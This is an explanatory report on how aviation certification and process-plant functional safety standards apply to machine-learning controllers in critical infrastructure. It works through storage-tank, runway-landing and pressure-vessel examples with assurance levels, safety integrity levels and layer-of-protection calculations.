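# Verifiable built-in safety for AI in critical infrastructure

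## What verifiable built-in safety means

Verifiable built-in safety is safety that follows from a system's design and that an independent party can check before the system goes into use. Aviation, nuclear power and the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have pursued it for decades. Operators in some of these fields, and on power grids, are now introducing machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data. Some of these controllers run equipment better than the ones they replaced, but their developers cannot fully predict what they will do in unfamiliar conditions. Should the operator of a grid, a plant or an aircraft be free to use an AI controller that performs better on average if nobody can show that it is safe?

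Verifiable built-in safety matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or major environmental or material damage. Operational technology is the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and run physical processes. A learned component is a system part whose behaviour came from training on data.

### The basic terms, applied to a storage tank

For example, a plant might draw flammable solvent, at a rate that changes through the day, from a tank 10 metres high with a floor area of 50 square metres. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and a learned controller sets the inflow. Its engineers trained it to keep the level steady and pumping costs low, and over an ordinary month it does both better than the old controller did.

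A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the methods of aircraft safety engineering to AI and locate hazards in a system's surroundings rather than in its mechanism. For a controller that fills a solvent tank, the obvious hazard is solvent overflowing, because its vapour can catch fire. If the same controller overfilled a water tank, it would at worst wet the floor. So it makes little sense to call the controller safe or unsafe before knowing which tank it fills.

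Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety as a matter of degree, and counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. That level can be very low. Commercial jets in 2022 had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, so someone who flew every day would, on average, be in one fatal accident in about 25,000 years. On this definition, a controller that "cannot be shown safe" may still be safe, but nobody can show whether its risk is below the tolerated level.

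A safety function is meant to bring a system to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a hazard arises. The tank's safety function is a separate level switch that closes the inlet valve when the solvent gets too high. To check it, an engineer needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. In this example, the specification is that the solvent level must never pass 9.5 metres.

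Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its specification. For the switch, arithmetic is enough. Suppose the pump delivers at most 0.1 cubic metres a second, the valve takes at most 60 seconds to close, and the switch misreads the level by at most 5 centimetres. While the valve closes, no more than 6 cubic metres can enter, and over 50 square metres of floor that lifts the level by 0.12 metres. If the switch trips at 9.3 metres, the highest level the tank can reach is

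9.3 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 9.47 metres,

just under the limit. An outsider can repeat the sum in a minute. It also holds whatever the learned controller does, provided that the controller cannot override the switch.

Verifying the learned controller itself is much harder. Someone would have to show that its choice of inflow keeps the solvent below 9.5 metres for every combination of level, demand and sensor reading. Showing this normally requires knowing how the implementation works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge seldom feasible for learned behaviour.

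Validation is the separate job of showing that the specification is right for the real situation. If the solvent foams and spills at a measured level of 9.4 metres, or if the drawings omit a second inlet, the tank would overflow even though the sum above is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by faulty verification. They trace modern aviation's failures to validation, because the requirements did not cover the real hazards. Their main example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

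The operational domain is the range of conditions in which a system is declared and shown to work. For the switch, one of these conditions is that the pump delivers no more than 0.1 cubic metres a second. If a maintenance crew fits a pump with twice that capacity, the worst-case level becomes 9.59 metres and the original verification no longer applies, even though the switch is unchanged. The learned controller's domain is harder to define because it depends partly on the training data. Months of data from ordinary demand may not include a case where the downstream plant trips and outflow stops at once.

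A safety case gathers all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The tank's safety case would include the list of hazards, the reasons for the 9.5-metre limit, the calculation, test records of the valve's closing time, and a rule for what happens when someone changes the pump. Other people can then challenge specific claims, and a regulator can use the case to decide whether to permit operation. Higher stakes require stronger evidence. Aviation grades the stakes by design assurance level, and the process industry grades them by safety integrity level.

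### Safety in the design and safety added to it

The plant has other ways to stop an overflow besides the level switch. Management could order an operator to inspect the tank every hour, which is safety by policy. The developers could penalise high levels during training until the controller avoids them. Or an operator could watch the level on a screen, ready to take over.

Each of these lowers the risk, and a sensible plant might use all of them. But an independent checker cannot establish from the design, before the tank goes into service, that any of them will work. The hourly inspection depends on people keeping to it, even at night. The penalty makes high levels less likely but doesn't set a maximum. The operator at the screen has to notice a problem in time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity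 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Bloomfield and Rushby liken reliance on further training to "the fox guarding the henhouse", although they are criticizing the safety frameworks of governments and frontier AI companies, not plant controllers.

The boundary between policy and design can move. A rule such as "Never pump faster than 0.1 cubic metres a second" is a policy while it is only a notice on the control-room wall, but it becomes part of the design once the plant installs a pump that cannot go faster.

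Training can also produce a controller that performs well on average but behaves dangerously. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train controllers, a program improves by trial and error to maximise the total reward it collects over time. Suppose the new tank controller saves one unit of cost a day compared with the old one but, without a switch to stop it, causes an overflow on average once in 10,000 days. If its designers set the penalty for an overflow at 5,000 units, the expected loss from overflows is 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5 units a day, so the new controller still comes out half a unit a day ahead. The training has worked correctly, since it maximised the quantity that the designers chose. A trial would probably not expose the problem either, since the chance of a full year without an overflow is about 96 per cent. Because the dangerous states are rare, data from normal running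 contain few of them.

### Advising, controlling and protecting

How much verifiable built-in safety matters depends on the learned component's role. The component has an advisory role when it supplies information or a recommendation and a person decides what to do, a control role when its output operates equipment such as a valve, and a protection role when the safety function itself relies on it. A model can change roles without any change to its code, because its role depends on what people connect it to.

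ENEOS Materials made such a change at its chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. At one distillation column, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while capturing as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning to train a controller on a simulator built from plant data. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a report from Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted before the engineers let it set the valves directly. It ran for 35 days in January and February 2022 without operators taking over, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption on 30 March 2023.

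This is a small learned controller, similar to the one in the tank example, that reads plant measurements and puts out a few settings. By 2026 it had been controlling for more than four years, but it has no protective role. Fixed rules limit its outputs, operators can switch it off, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that force a safe action when a reading passes a limit). The seller and its customer report a 40 per cent cut in steam use compared with people adjusting valves by hand. They used that comparison because conventional automatic control had not worked well enough for the task. Yokogawa also sponsored the conference report.

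Perception models turn images, sound or other raw signals into a judgement about the world, such as whether an insulator has a crack. One might read the tank's level from a camera image. Their use in infrastructure is less well documented publicly. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), published on 17 September, lists facility inspections among the tasks for which utilities increasingly use AI, but it does not specify the technique, so this is only a probable example of perception. An inspection tool normally advises a maintenance crew, which decides on the repair. If engineers fed a camera's reading directly into the tank controller, every misreading would become a control error.

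Forecasting and advisory tools predict demand, weather or equipment trouble. Larson (2026) reported in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* on 3 September that forecasting was saving Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, up to $100,000 an hour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT says machine learning improves forecasts and gives control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. Although these tools only advise, they can still contribute to an accident, for instance when a forecast of low demand leads a scheduler to keep too few power stations in reserve.

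Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text in response to instructions. Developers turn them into agents by letting them use other software and carry out several steps on their own. In 2025, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, and the software company OATI began a pilot using agents to check outage requests, in which the owner of a line or generator asks to take it out of service. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro reports that the agents were in production by 2026 and checked more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before human reviewers started work. Khuhro is an OATI executive, so the performance figures are the vendor's.

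The CAISO agents have an advisory role. When the pilot began, CAISO's Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep the final decision, and Khuhro reports that reviewers still have it. Another OATI executive made a grander claim in Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, saying the project made California the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", but no agent switches a line in the published descriptions. Process plants also have language-model tools in an advisory role. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making* describes an assistant that warned operators of alarms five to ten minutes ahead and was released commercially in March 2026 after trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies.

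None of these systems has a protective role. The closest example is an entry in CISA's table of established and potential applications, which mentions small predictive models on local controllers that help maintain "a known safe state". The table does not distinguish uses already in service from those that are only possible. It places predictive models mostly close to the equipment and language models mostly in business networks.

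The examples are also the ones that companies chose to publicise. New York's utility regulator voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report twice a year on their use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (13 October 2026) reported that Connecticut's attorney general said he knew utilities in his state were using AI, but that the extent and scope were not publicly available. The power industry also has no agreed way to decide when such a system is ready. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* (August 2026) reported that the Electric Power Research Institute, the US industry's research body, had only just started work on a common framework with more than 25 organisations.

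Four positions compete over what an operator should have to show before a learned component may control or protect:

1. Learned components should stay out of safety functions altogether, however well they perform.
2. A learned component may control equipment if a guard, meaning a simple and verified monitor, can block its output and hand over to an equally simple and verified fallback controller.
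3. Developers should prove that the learned component's own behaviour meets a specification, within a stated model of the world.
4. Regulators should judge a learned component by its record in service, compared with the people or conventional systems that it replaces.

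## How aviation certifies safety and what it accepts from machine learning

Before an aircraft can carry passengers, its maker has to convince a regulator that the design is safe. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both require more than a good record in test flights. The maker must show, for each of the aircraft's functions, what could fail, how bad each failure would be, and why it will be rare enough.

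### From a hazard to a design assurance level

During an automatic landing in fog, software on the aircraft turns radio beams from the runway's transmitters into steering commands until the wheels touch the ground. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways this function could fail and what each failure would do to the people on board. If the guidance drops out at 300 metres and a warning sounds, the pilots can climb away and try again. But if it drifts to one side of the runway at 15 metres with no warning, the pilots have almost no time to notice, and many people could die. The engineers have to treat the whole function as strictly as this worse failure requires.

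Each severity class has a maximum tolerated failure rate and a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. The scale for large passenger aircraft is shown below.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest tolerated rate per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10,000,000 | B |
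| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier crew workload | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to accident records. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in aircraft systems, which makes one in 10 million. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures of this kind and shared the allowance among them:

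(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The figure of 100 was a round guess, but the result is strict enough. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, logs 90 million hours, so the expected number of silent drifts over the fleet's life is 0.09.

Engineers can reach such a rate with hardware that is much less reliable. If one landing computer fails about once in 100,000 hours, two independent computers fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. (The rules also forbid a design in which any single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.)

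Multiplying the two computers' failure probabilities does not work for software. If both run the same program, a mistake in it will affect both at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Software also doesn't wear out. A wrong line of code is there from the first day, and the program's failure rate depends on whether such a line exists and how often the inputs that trigger it occur. Engineers can't tell whether an undiscovered error remains, and testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take billions of hours.

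So aviation assigns software a level of rigour instead of a failure probability. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, rules out converting that level into a failure rate for use in the safety calculation. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for the hardware, then argue that the software was developed and checked carefully enough for the worst outcome it could cause. Nobody has derived the link between that care and a failure rate of one in a billion. The support for the link is mostly historical, and a large part of it is Bloomfield and Rushby's remark that they know of no modern aircraft accident caused by faulty verification.

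The required level depends on the category of aircraft as well as the severity of the failure, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the body that writes Europe's aviation equipment standards. A catastrophic failure requires DAL A on a large passenger aircraft but may need only DAL C on many small private aircraft, because fewer people are at risk and a maker of light aircraft could hardly afford an airliner's software process. EUROCAE set up a working group in 2023 because developers of lower-risk aircraft wanted the burden reduced further.

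### What DO-178C requires

The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published DO-178C in 2011 (the European edition is ED-12C), and both the FAA and EASA accept it. The number of objectives it sets rises with the level, from 26 at DAL D to 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. For 30 of the 71 at DAL A, someone other than the developer has to do the checking.

Most of the objectives concern a chain from requirements to running code. For the landing software, a high-level requirement might be to raise the aircraft's nose just before touchdown. Engineers refine it into low-level requirements, such as "if the height is below 15 metres and landing mode is on, begin raising the nose", and a programmer writes code for each one. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that a reviewer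 can check whether the two match.

Engineers also write the tests from the requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says these must cover failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data as well as normal flight. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise, called structural coverage. At DAL C, the tests must execute every statement. At DAL B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, so the nose-raising rule needs one test where it fires and one where it doesn't. At DAL A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This rule then needs three tests: low with landing mode on, low with landing mode off, and high with landing mode on.

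Coverage is mainly a way to find behaviour that no requirement specifies. Suppose a programmer left in a line that switches landing mode off on 29 February. No requirement mentions that date, so no test based on the requirements would use it, and the coverage record would show that the line never ran. Somebody would then have to explain the line or delete it.

### Where machine learning breaks the chain

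Many airports lack the radio beams that guide automatic landings. For an aircraft to land automatically at one of them, engineers might put a camera in its nose and train a neural network to find the runway in the image and estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A neural network is a program that combines its inputs by multiplying and adding, using many numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. EASA tested parts of its 2024 guidance for machine learning on a visual landing system, using earlier joint work with the company Daedalean.

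Nobody can write requirements that describe a runway in every light, season and state of repair, so the training images have to serve as the requirements. SAE International, an engineering standards body, formed a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019 to work out what this means for certification. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988 or ER-022, is a statement of concerns that compares existing standards with machine learning development practice. The committee later summarised the gap in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. In ordinary avionics, people design software for other people to read, and the source code traces to functional requirements. A trained model's low-level design is produced by the machine, and people cannot directly understand it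 or trace it to the intended function.

For the runway network, this means a reviewer can check the multiplication and addition but cannot tell whether a particular weight should be 0.31 or 0.29. No individual weight can be traced to the requirement about worn runway markings, or to any other requirement.

Structural coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note that every input exercises all the neurons (the network's computing units) to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. One photograph of a runway could therefore satisfy the measure, and no unexecuted line of code would reveal that the network had learned to steer towards a motorway at dusk.

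Trained models are difficult to certify because they have no written rule that an outsider could compare with their answers. The difficulty is sometimes attributed to randomness instead. The joint committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, argue that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. They are mostly right about a network whose weights no longer change. The same image produces the same answer every time, though a slightly different image can sometimes produce a surprisingly different one.

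### The draft standard for learned components

The committee's solution is a new standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. It leaves DO-178C and the aircraft-level safety process unchanged and adds a layer between them for the learned component.

In that layer, engineers first set the boundary of the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. They treat the constituent as a single item for assurance. In the landing example, it would include the network, the code that crops and brightens the camera image, and the code that turns the network's output into a distance. Everything outside the boundary goes through the usual standards.

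The draft sets out a W-shaped life cycle. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other from small tests to tests of the whole system. The W joins two Vs, the first for learning and the second for putting the result on an aircraft.

For the runway network, the first V might go like this:

1. Engineers state what the network must do and its operational domain, for example to give the distance from the centreline to within 5 metres, by day, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility.
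2. They derive requirements for the data. The images have to cover the kinds of runway, sun angles, weather and surface wear in that domain, with correct labels and no important gaps.
3. They split the images into a training set, a set for tuning (which machine-learning engineers confusingly call validation data) and a test set.
4. They train the network, fix its weights, and check it against its requirements on the test images.

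In the second V, engineers move the fixed network to the airborne computer. Developers usually train the network on powerful machines, in programming languages that may be unsuitable for flight, while the airborne version has to run with far less memory and computing power. Programmers write the airborne version under DO-178C, and a separate standard, DO-254, covers the hardware. Engineers must then show that the network behaves as it did before the move. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that testing individual pieces of software cannot show this, so engineers must check the network once it is part of the larger system.

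EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance". Under its guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers should also keep a record from which an auditor can reconstruct how a given version of the model was made, from raw data through each training run. This restores part of what was lost, because if the network misjudges snow-covered runways, an investigator can find out how many snowy images it was trained on and who labelled them. But a reviewer still can't confirm that the design is right by reading it, since the record only shows where the behaviour came from.

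Certification therefore relies more on measured performance. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is odd for aviation, which gave software a level because nobody could measure its failure rate. The measurements also fall well short of the strictest target. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a standard rule by which 100,000 independent approaches without an error would support an error rate below about 3 in 100,000 approaches, at 95 per cent confidence. With one approach per three-hour flight, that is about one error in 100,000 flight hours, which matches the limit for a major failure but is 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

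As the committee presented it in August 2025, the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that come with the right answer. The model may not keep learning in service, and developers cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment yields a level above DAL C. The committee's stated reason is that the technology is new, and Bezzecchi and colleagues add that its members have not agreed on guidance for DAL A or B. The first issue also excludes information security and human factors. The ENEOS valve controller would not be eligible even if a failure did little harm, because it learned by reinforcement. A later issue is to cover reinforcement learning.

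The cap applies to the assurance level and not directly to the severity of a failure. So on a small aircraft where even components whose failure would be catastrophic need only DAL C, the first issue could in principle cover a learned component whose failure would kill everyone on board.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on the development process and gives too little attention to the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA has described properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system, including the expected error, the confidence in an output, the sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. The FAA's concern seems fair because reviewers can read ordinary code and check it against the process that produced it, but have much less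 to read in a neural network. A careful process is therefore weaker evidence that the network is sound.

EASA was more worried about the timetable, which has slipped. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE moved the target to the third quarter of 2026 in its annual report. In late October its web page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, and Tan also called it a draft that month. A report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

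### What EASA and the FAA accept so far

EASA grades AI by how much authority it has, separately from how bad a failure would be. EASA (2026), a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, sets out four levels. At Level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. On this scale, the Californian outage-checking agents would be at Level 1, and the ENEOS controller would be closest to Level 2.

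A system can have a low AI level and still need a high design assurance level. If the runway network only shows the pilot a number, it is at Level 1. But a pilot who steers by that number in poor visibility could crash if it is wrong, so the network might still need DAL A. In its paper, EASA cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough alone, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

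Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only systems whose learned parts are below DAL B and were trained by supervised learning before use. EASA also refuses to lower a learned component's assurance level merely because it is part of a larger system. In conventional design, a part can sometimes have a lower level if an independent part with a higher level backs it up. If EASA maintains its refusal, adding a guard to a learned controller might make the aircraft safer without making the controller easier to certify.

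EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal refers to the ED-324 draft, so the delay to that standard matters for the rules too. The proposal is generic, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

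EASA's technical guidance has moved further ahead of its rules. The March 2024 edition of its concept paper covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, which would include operations where the human is remote or absent. The new issue widens what EASA is prepared to discuss with a developer, but it is still a draft, and even the final concept paper would not be a regulation.

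Approvals have been slow to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who runs EASA's AI programme, thought an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approval and describes assistance to aircrew as something developers are exploring.

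The FAA started from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap requires developers to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-criticality functions. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. When a project raises something new, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in a document called an issue paper.

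Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through this process. Its function recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the small network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins described the network's operational domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify novel machine-learning algorithms. (Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins.)

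Collins chose a function at DAL D, where a bad recommendation wastes some fuel or adds a little work, and the pilot makes the decision anyway. DO-178C requires developers to trace source code to low-level requirements and measure structural coverage only from DAL C upward. The network therefore passed at the one safety-related level where the objectives that machine learning cannot meet don't apply. This result doesn't show that the new kinds of evidence can replace those objectives, which only a DAL C project would test.

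The FAA's research arm was more guarded. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, reviews methods for checking learned components in uses such as flight control and collision avoidance (where researchers have had some success in proving properties of small networks). It finds that it is still unclear how to certify these components with confidence, and recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the learned component in flight. The work ran from 2021 to 2024, so it can't be taken as a judgement on the latest drafts, but ED-324 is meant to fill the need it describes.

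### What other infrastructure could borrow

Several parts of this system could be used outside aviation. A chemical plant can base the amount of evidence it requires on how bad a failure would be, though it would have to set its own grades, since these already differ between airliners and light aircraft. It can also have the controller checked by people who did not build it, and declare an operational domain. EASA suggests that regulators ask every applicant where the boundaries of that domain lie and what the system should not be used for. A grid operator could answer both questions about a learned controller today.

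Aviation's economics are harder to copy, because manufacturers can spread the cost of certification over many identical aircraft. Suppose the data, tests and reviews for a learned component cost $20 million. A manufacturer that installs it in 1,000 identical aircraft pays $20,000 for each. A refinery with a one-of-a-kind distillation column pays the full $20 million, and much of the evidence would be of little use to another refinery with different pipes, feedstock and sensors.

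Large fleets also help after approval. When a fault appears on one aircraft, the manufacturer and the regulator can correct it on every other aircraft of that type. They also learn about the design from the whole fleet's flying hours, while a plant's engineers have mainly the history of their own plant. Runway markings and radio signals are also much the same wherever aircraft fly.

In aviation, a few authorities decide whether to certify a product before it enters service, and they largely accept one another's findings. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reported that the two agencies had agreed to align their approval routes for new technology more closely. Bezzecchi and colleagues think that even a lasting split between these two would raise costs enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft. By contrast, a company that sells a learned controller to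 American electric utilities may have to deal with a different utility commission in each state.

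## How process plants keep safety separate from control

Aviation regulators examine the software that flies the aircraft, but engineers at chemical plants and refineries mostly leave the controller uncertified and install a second system that stops the process when something goes wrong. A company can therefore put a learned controller in charge of a chemical process without proving much about the controller, as long as the second system is reliable enough. The more often the controller fails to keep the process safe, the more reliable the second system must be.

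The main standard is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, to process plants. Broadly, manufacturers follow IEC 61508 when they design safety devices, and plant operators follow IEC 61511 when they combine those devices into a working system. The IEC published the second edition of IEC 61511 as *Functional safety* (2016). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2003 first edition word for word as *Functional safety* (2009).

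### Two systems on one vessel

In a simple example, a steel vessel holds flammable gas at 10 bar. A sensor measures the pressure, and the basic process control system keeps it steady by opening or closing an inlet valve. This system runs continuously, and a learned controller like the one at ENEOS would be part of it.

The safety instrumented system is separate from the control system and usually takes no action. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) divides such a system into input elements, a logic solver and final elements. On this vessel, those would be a second pressure sensor, a small computer whose only rule is to close the shutdown valve if the pressure passes 14 bar, and the valve itself. Each task of this kind is called a safety instrumented function. Once the system has closed the valve, it must normally keep the valve closed until someone performs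 a reset.

A well-known diagram in IEC 61511 shows a plant's protections as layers around the process. The control system and the operators who watch it form the innermost layer. The next layer prevents an accident after control has failed, using the shutdown function, alarms that prompt an operator to act, and relief valves, which let gas out when the pressure gets too high. Measures that limit the damage, such as water sprays, come next, followed by the plant's firefighters and the town's.

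Suppose the company saves money by connecting one pressure sensor to both systems. If the sensor sticks at 9 bar, the control system lets in more gas to bring the reading up to 10, and the safety system never receives a reading of 14. This is a common-cause failure, because one fault starts the hazard and disables the protection against it. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, quotes the clause of IEC 61511 against sharing a device whose failure could have both effects. The standard's first edition allowed an exception if an analysis confirmed that the overall risk was acceptable.

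Independence also applies to software. A note in the first edition says that programming access to non-safety functions must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. So an engineer who retrains the learned controller should be unable to change the 14-bar limit by mistake. (An attacker who wants to change it is a harder problem.)

The explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005 showed the value of keeping safety separate from control. Petrol overflowed from a tank and the vapour exploded. An accident map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists safety alarms that ran on the ordinary control system among the causes. The tank also had a high-level switch, but the company that installed and maintained it did not understand that the design was unsuitable as independent overfill protection. The official investigators recommended a high-integrity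 system to prevent overfilling, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks*, a draft standard from the regulators of major-accident sites (the COMAH Competent Authority), then called for automatic protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge.

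### The four safety integrity levels

A shutdown function can be broken for months before anyone notices, because the process rarely needs it. Engineers therefore measure it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when the process needs it.

Suppose the function on the gas vessel develops a hidden fault, such as a stuck valve, about once in 100 years. Technicians test it once a year and repair any fault they find. On average, a fault stays hidden for half a year, so the function is out of action for half a year in every 100 years. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.5 / 100 = 0.005, or 5 in 1,000.

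IEC 61511 divides these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The function on the vessel, at 5 in 1,000, is in the SIL 2 range. The British draft for petrol tanks requires at least SIL 1. SIL 4 is rare in process plants. Under IEC 61511, designers should avoid it where they reasonably can, because that level is hard to achieve and to maintain over the system's life. They should first consider a safer process or another layer of protection.

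These probabilities suit hardware much better than software, for the same reason that aviation doesn't give software a failure rate. IEC 61511 acknowledges in a note that many systematic causes of failure, such as design mistakes, "can only be assessed qualitatively". If engineers replaced the vessel's 14-bar rule with a neural network, they could still calculate how often the sensor and the valve would fail, but they would have no comparable way to calculate how often the network would fail to close the valve.

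### A layer-of-protection calculation

The earlier calculation for the solvent tank assumed that the level switch worked. Layer-of-protection analysis allows for every protection sometimes failing. Engineers estimate how often something starts the hazard, then multiply that frequency by each independent layer's probability of failing to stop it.

On the gas vessel, suppose a control failure drives the pressure up 0.1 times a year, or once in 10 years, and the relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100. With no shutdown function, the vessel would burst

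0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year.

The company has decided to tolerate 0.000005 bursts a year, which is one in 200,000 years. The shutdown function may therefore fail with a probability of at most

0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.005,

or 5 times in 1,000 demands. This is SIL 2, and the function that technicians test once a year just meets it. The company has to specify the number as well as the level, because a function that fails 9 times in 1,000 is also SIL 2 but would miss the target.

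Now suppose the company installs an AI controller that uses less energy but drives the pressure too high once a year. The relief valve alone would leave 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 bursts a year, so the shutdown function may fail at most

0.000005 / 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 5 times in 10,000 demands, which is SIL 3. The energy savings don't enter the calculation, however large they are.

The company could still use the AI controller if it paid for more protection. Testing the shutdown function ten times as often, about every five weeks, would reduce its probability of failure to 0.0005, though some tests might interrupt production. Testing alone may not be enough, because IEC 61511 also sets minimum requirements for duplicate hardware. Alternatively, the company could keep the existing function and add an independent layer that fails at most 1 time in 10:

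0.01 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.000005 bursts a year.

If a controller fails ten times as often, the plant needs one extra protection layer of modest quality, and the company can compare the cost of that layer with the energy the controller would save.

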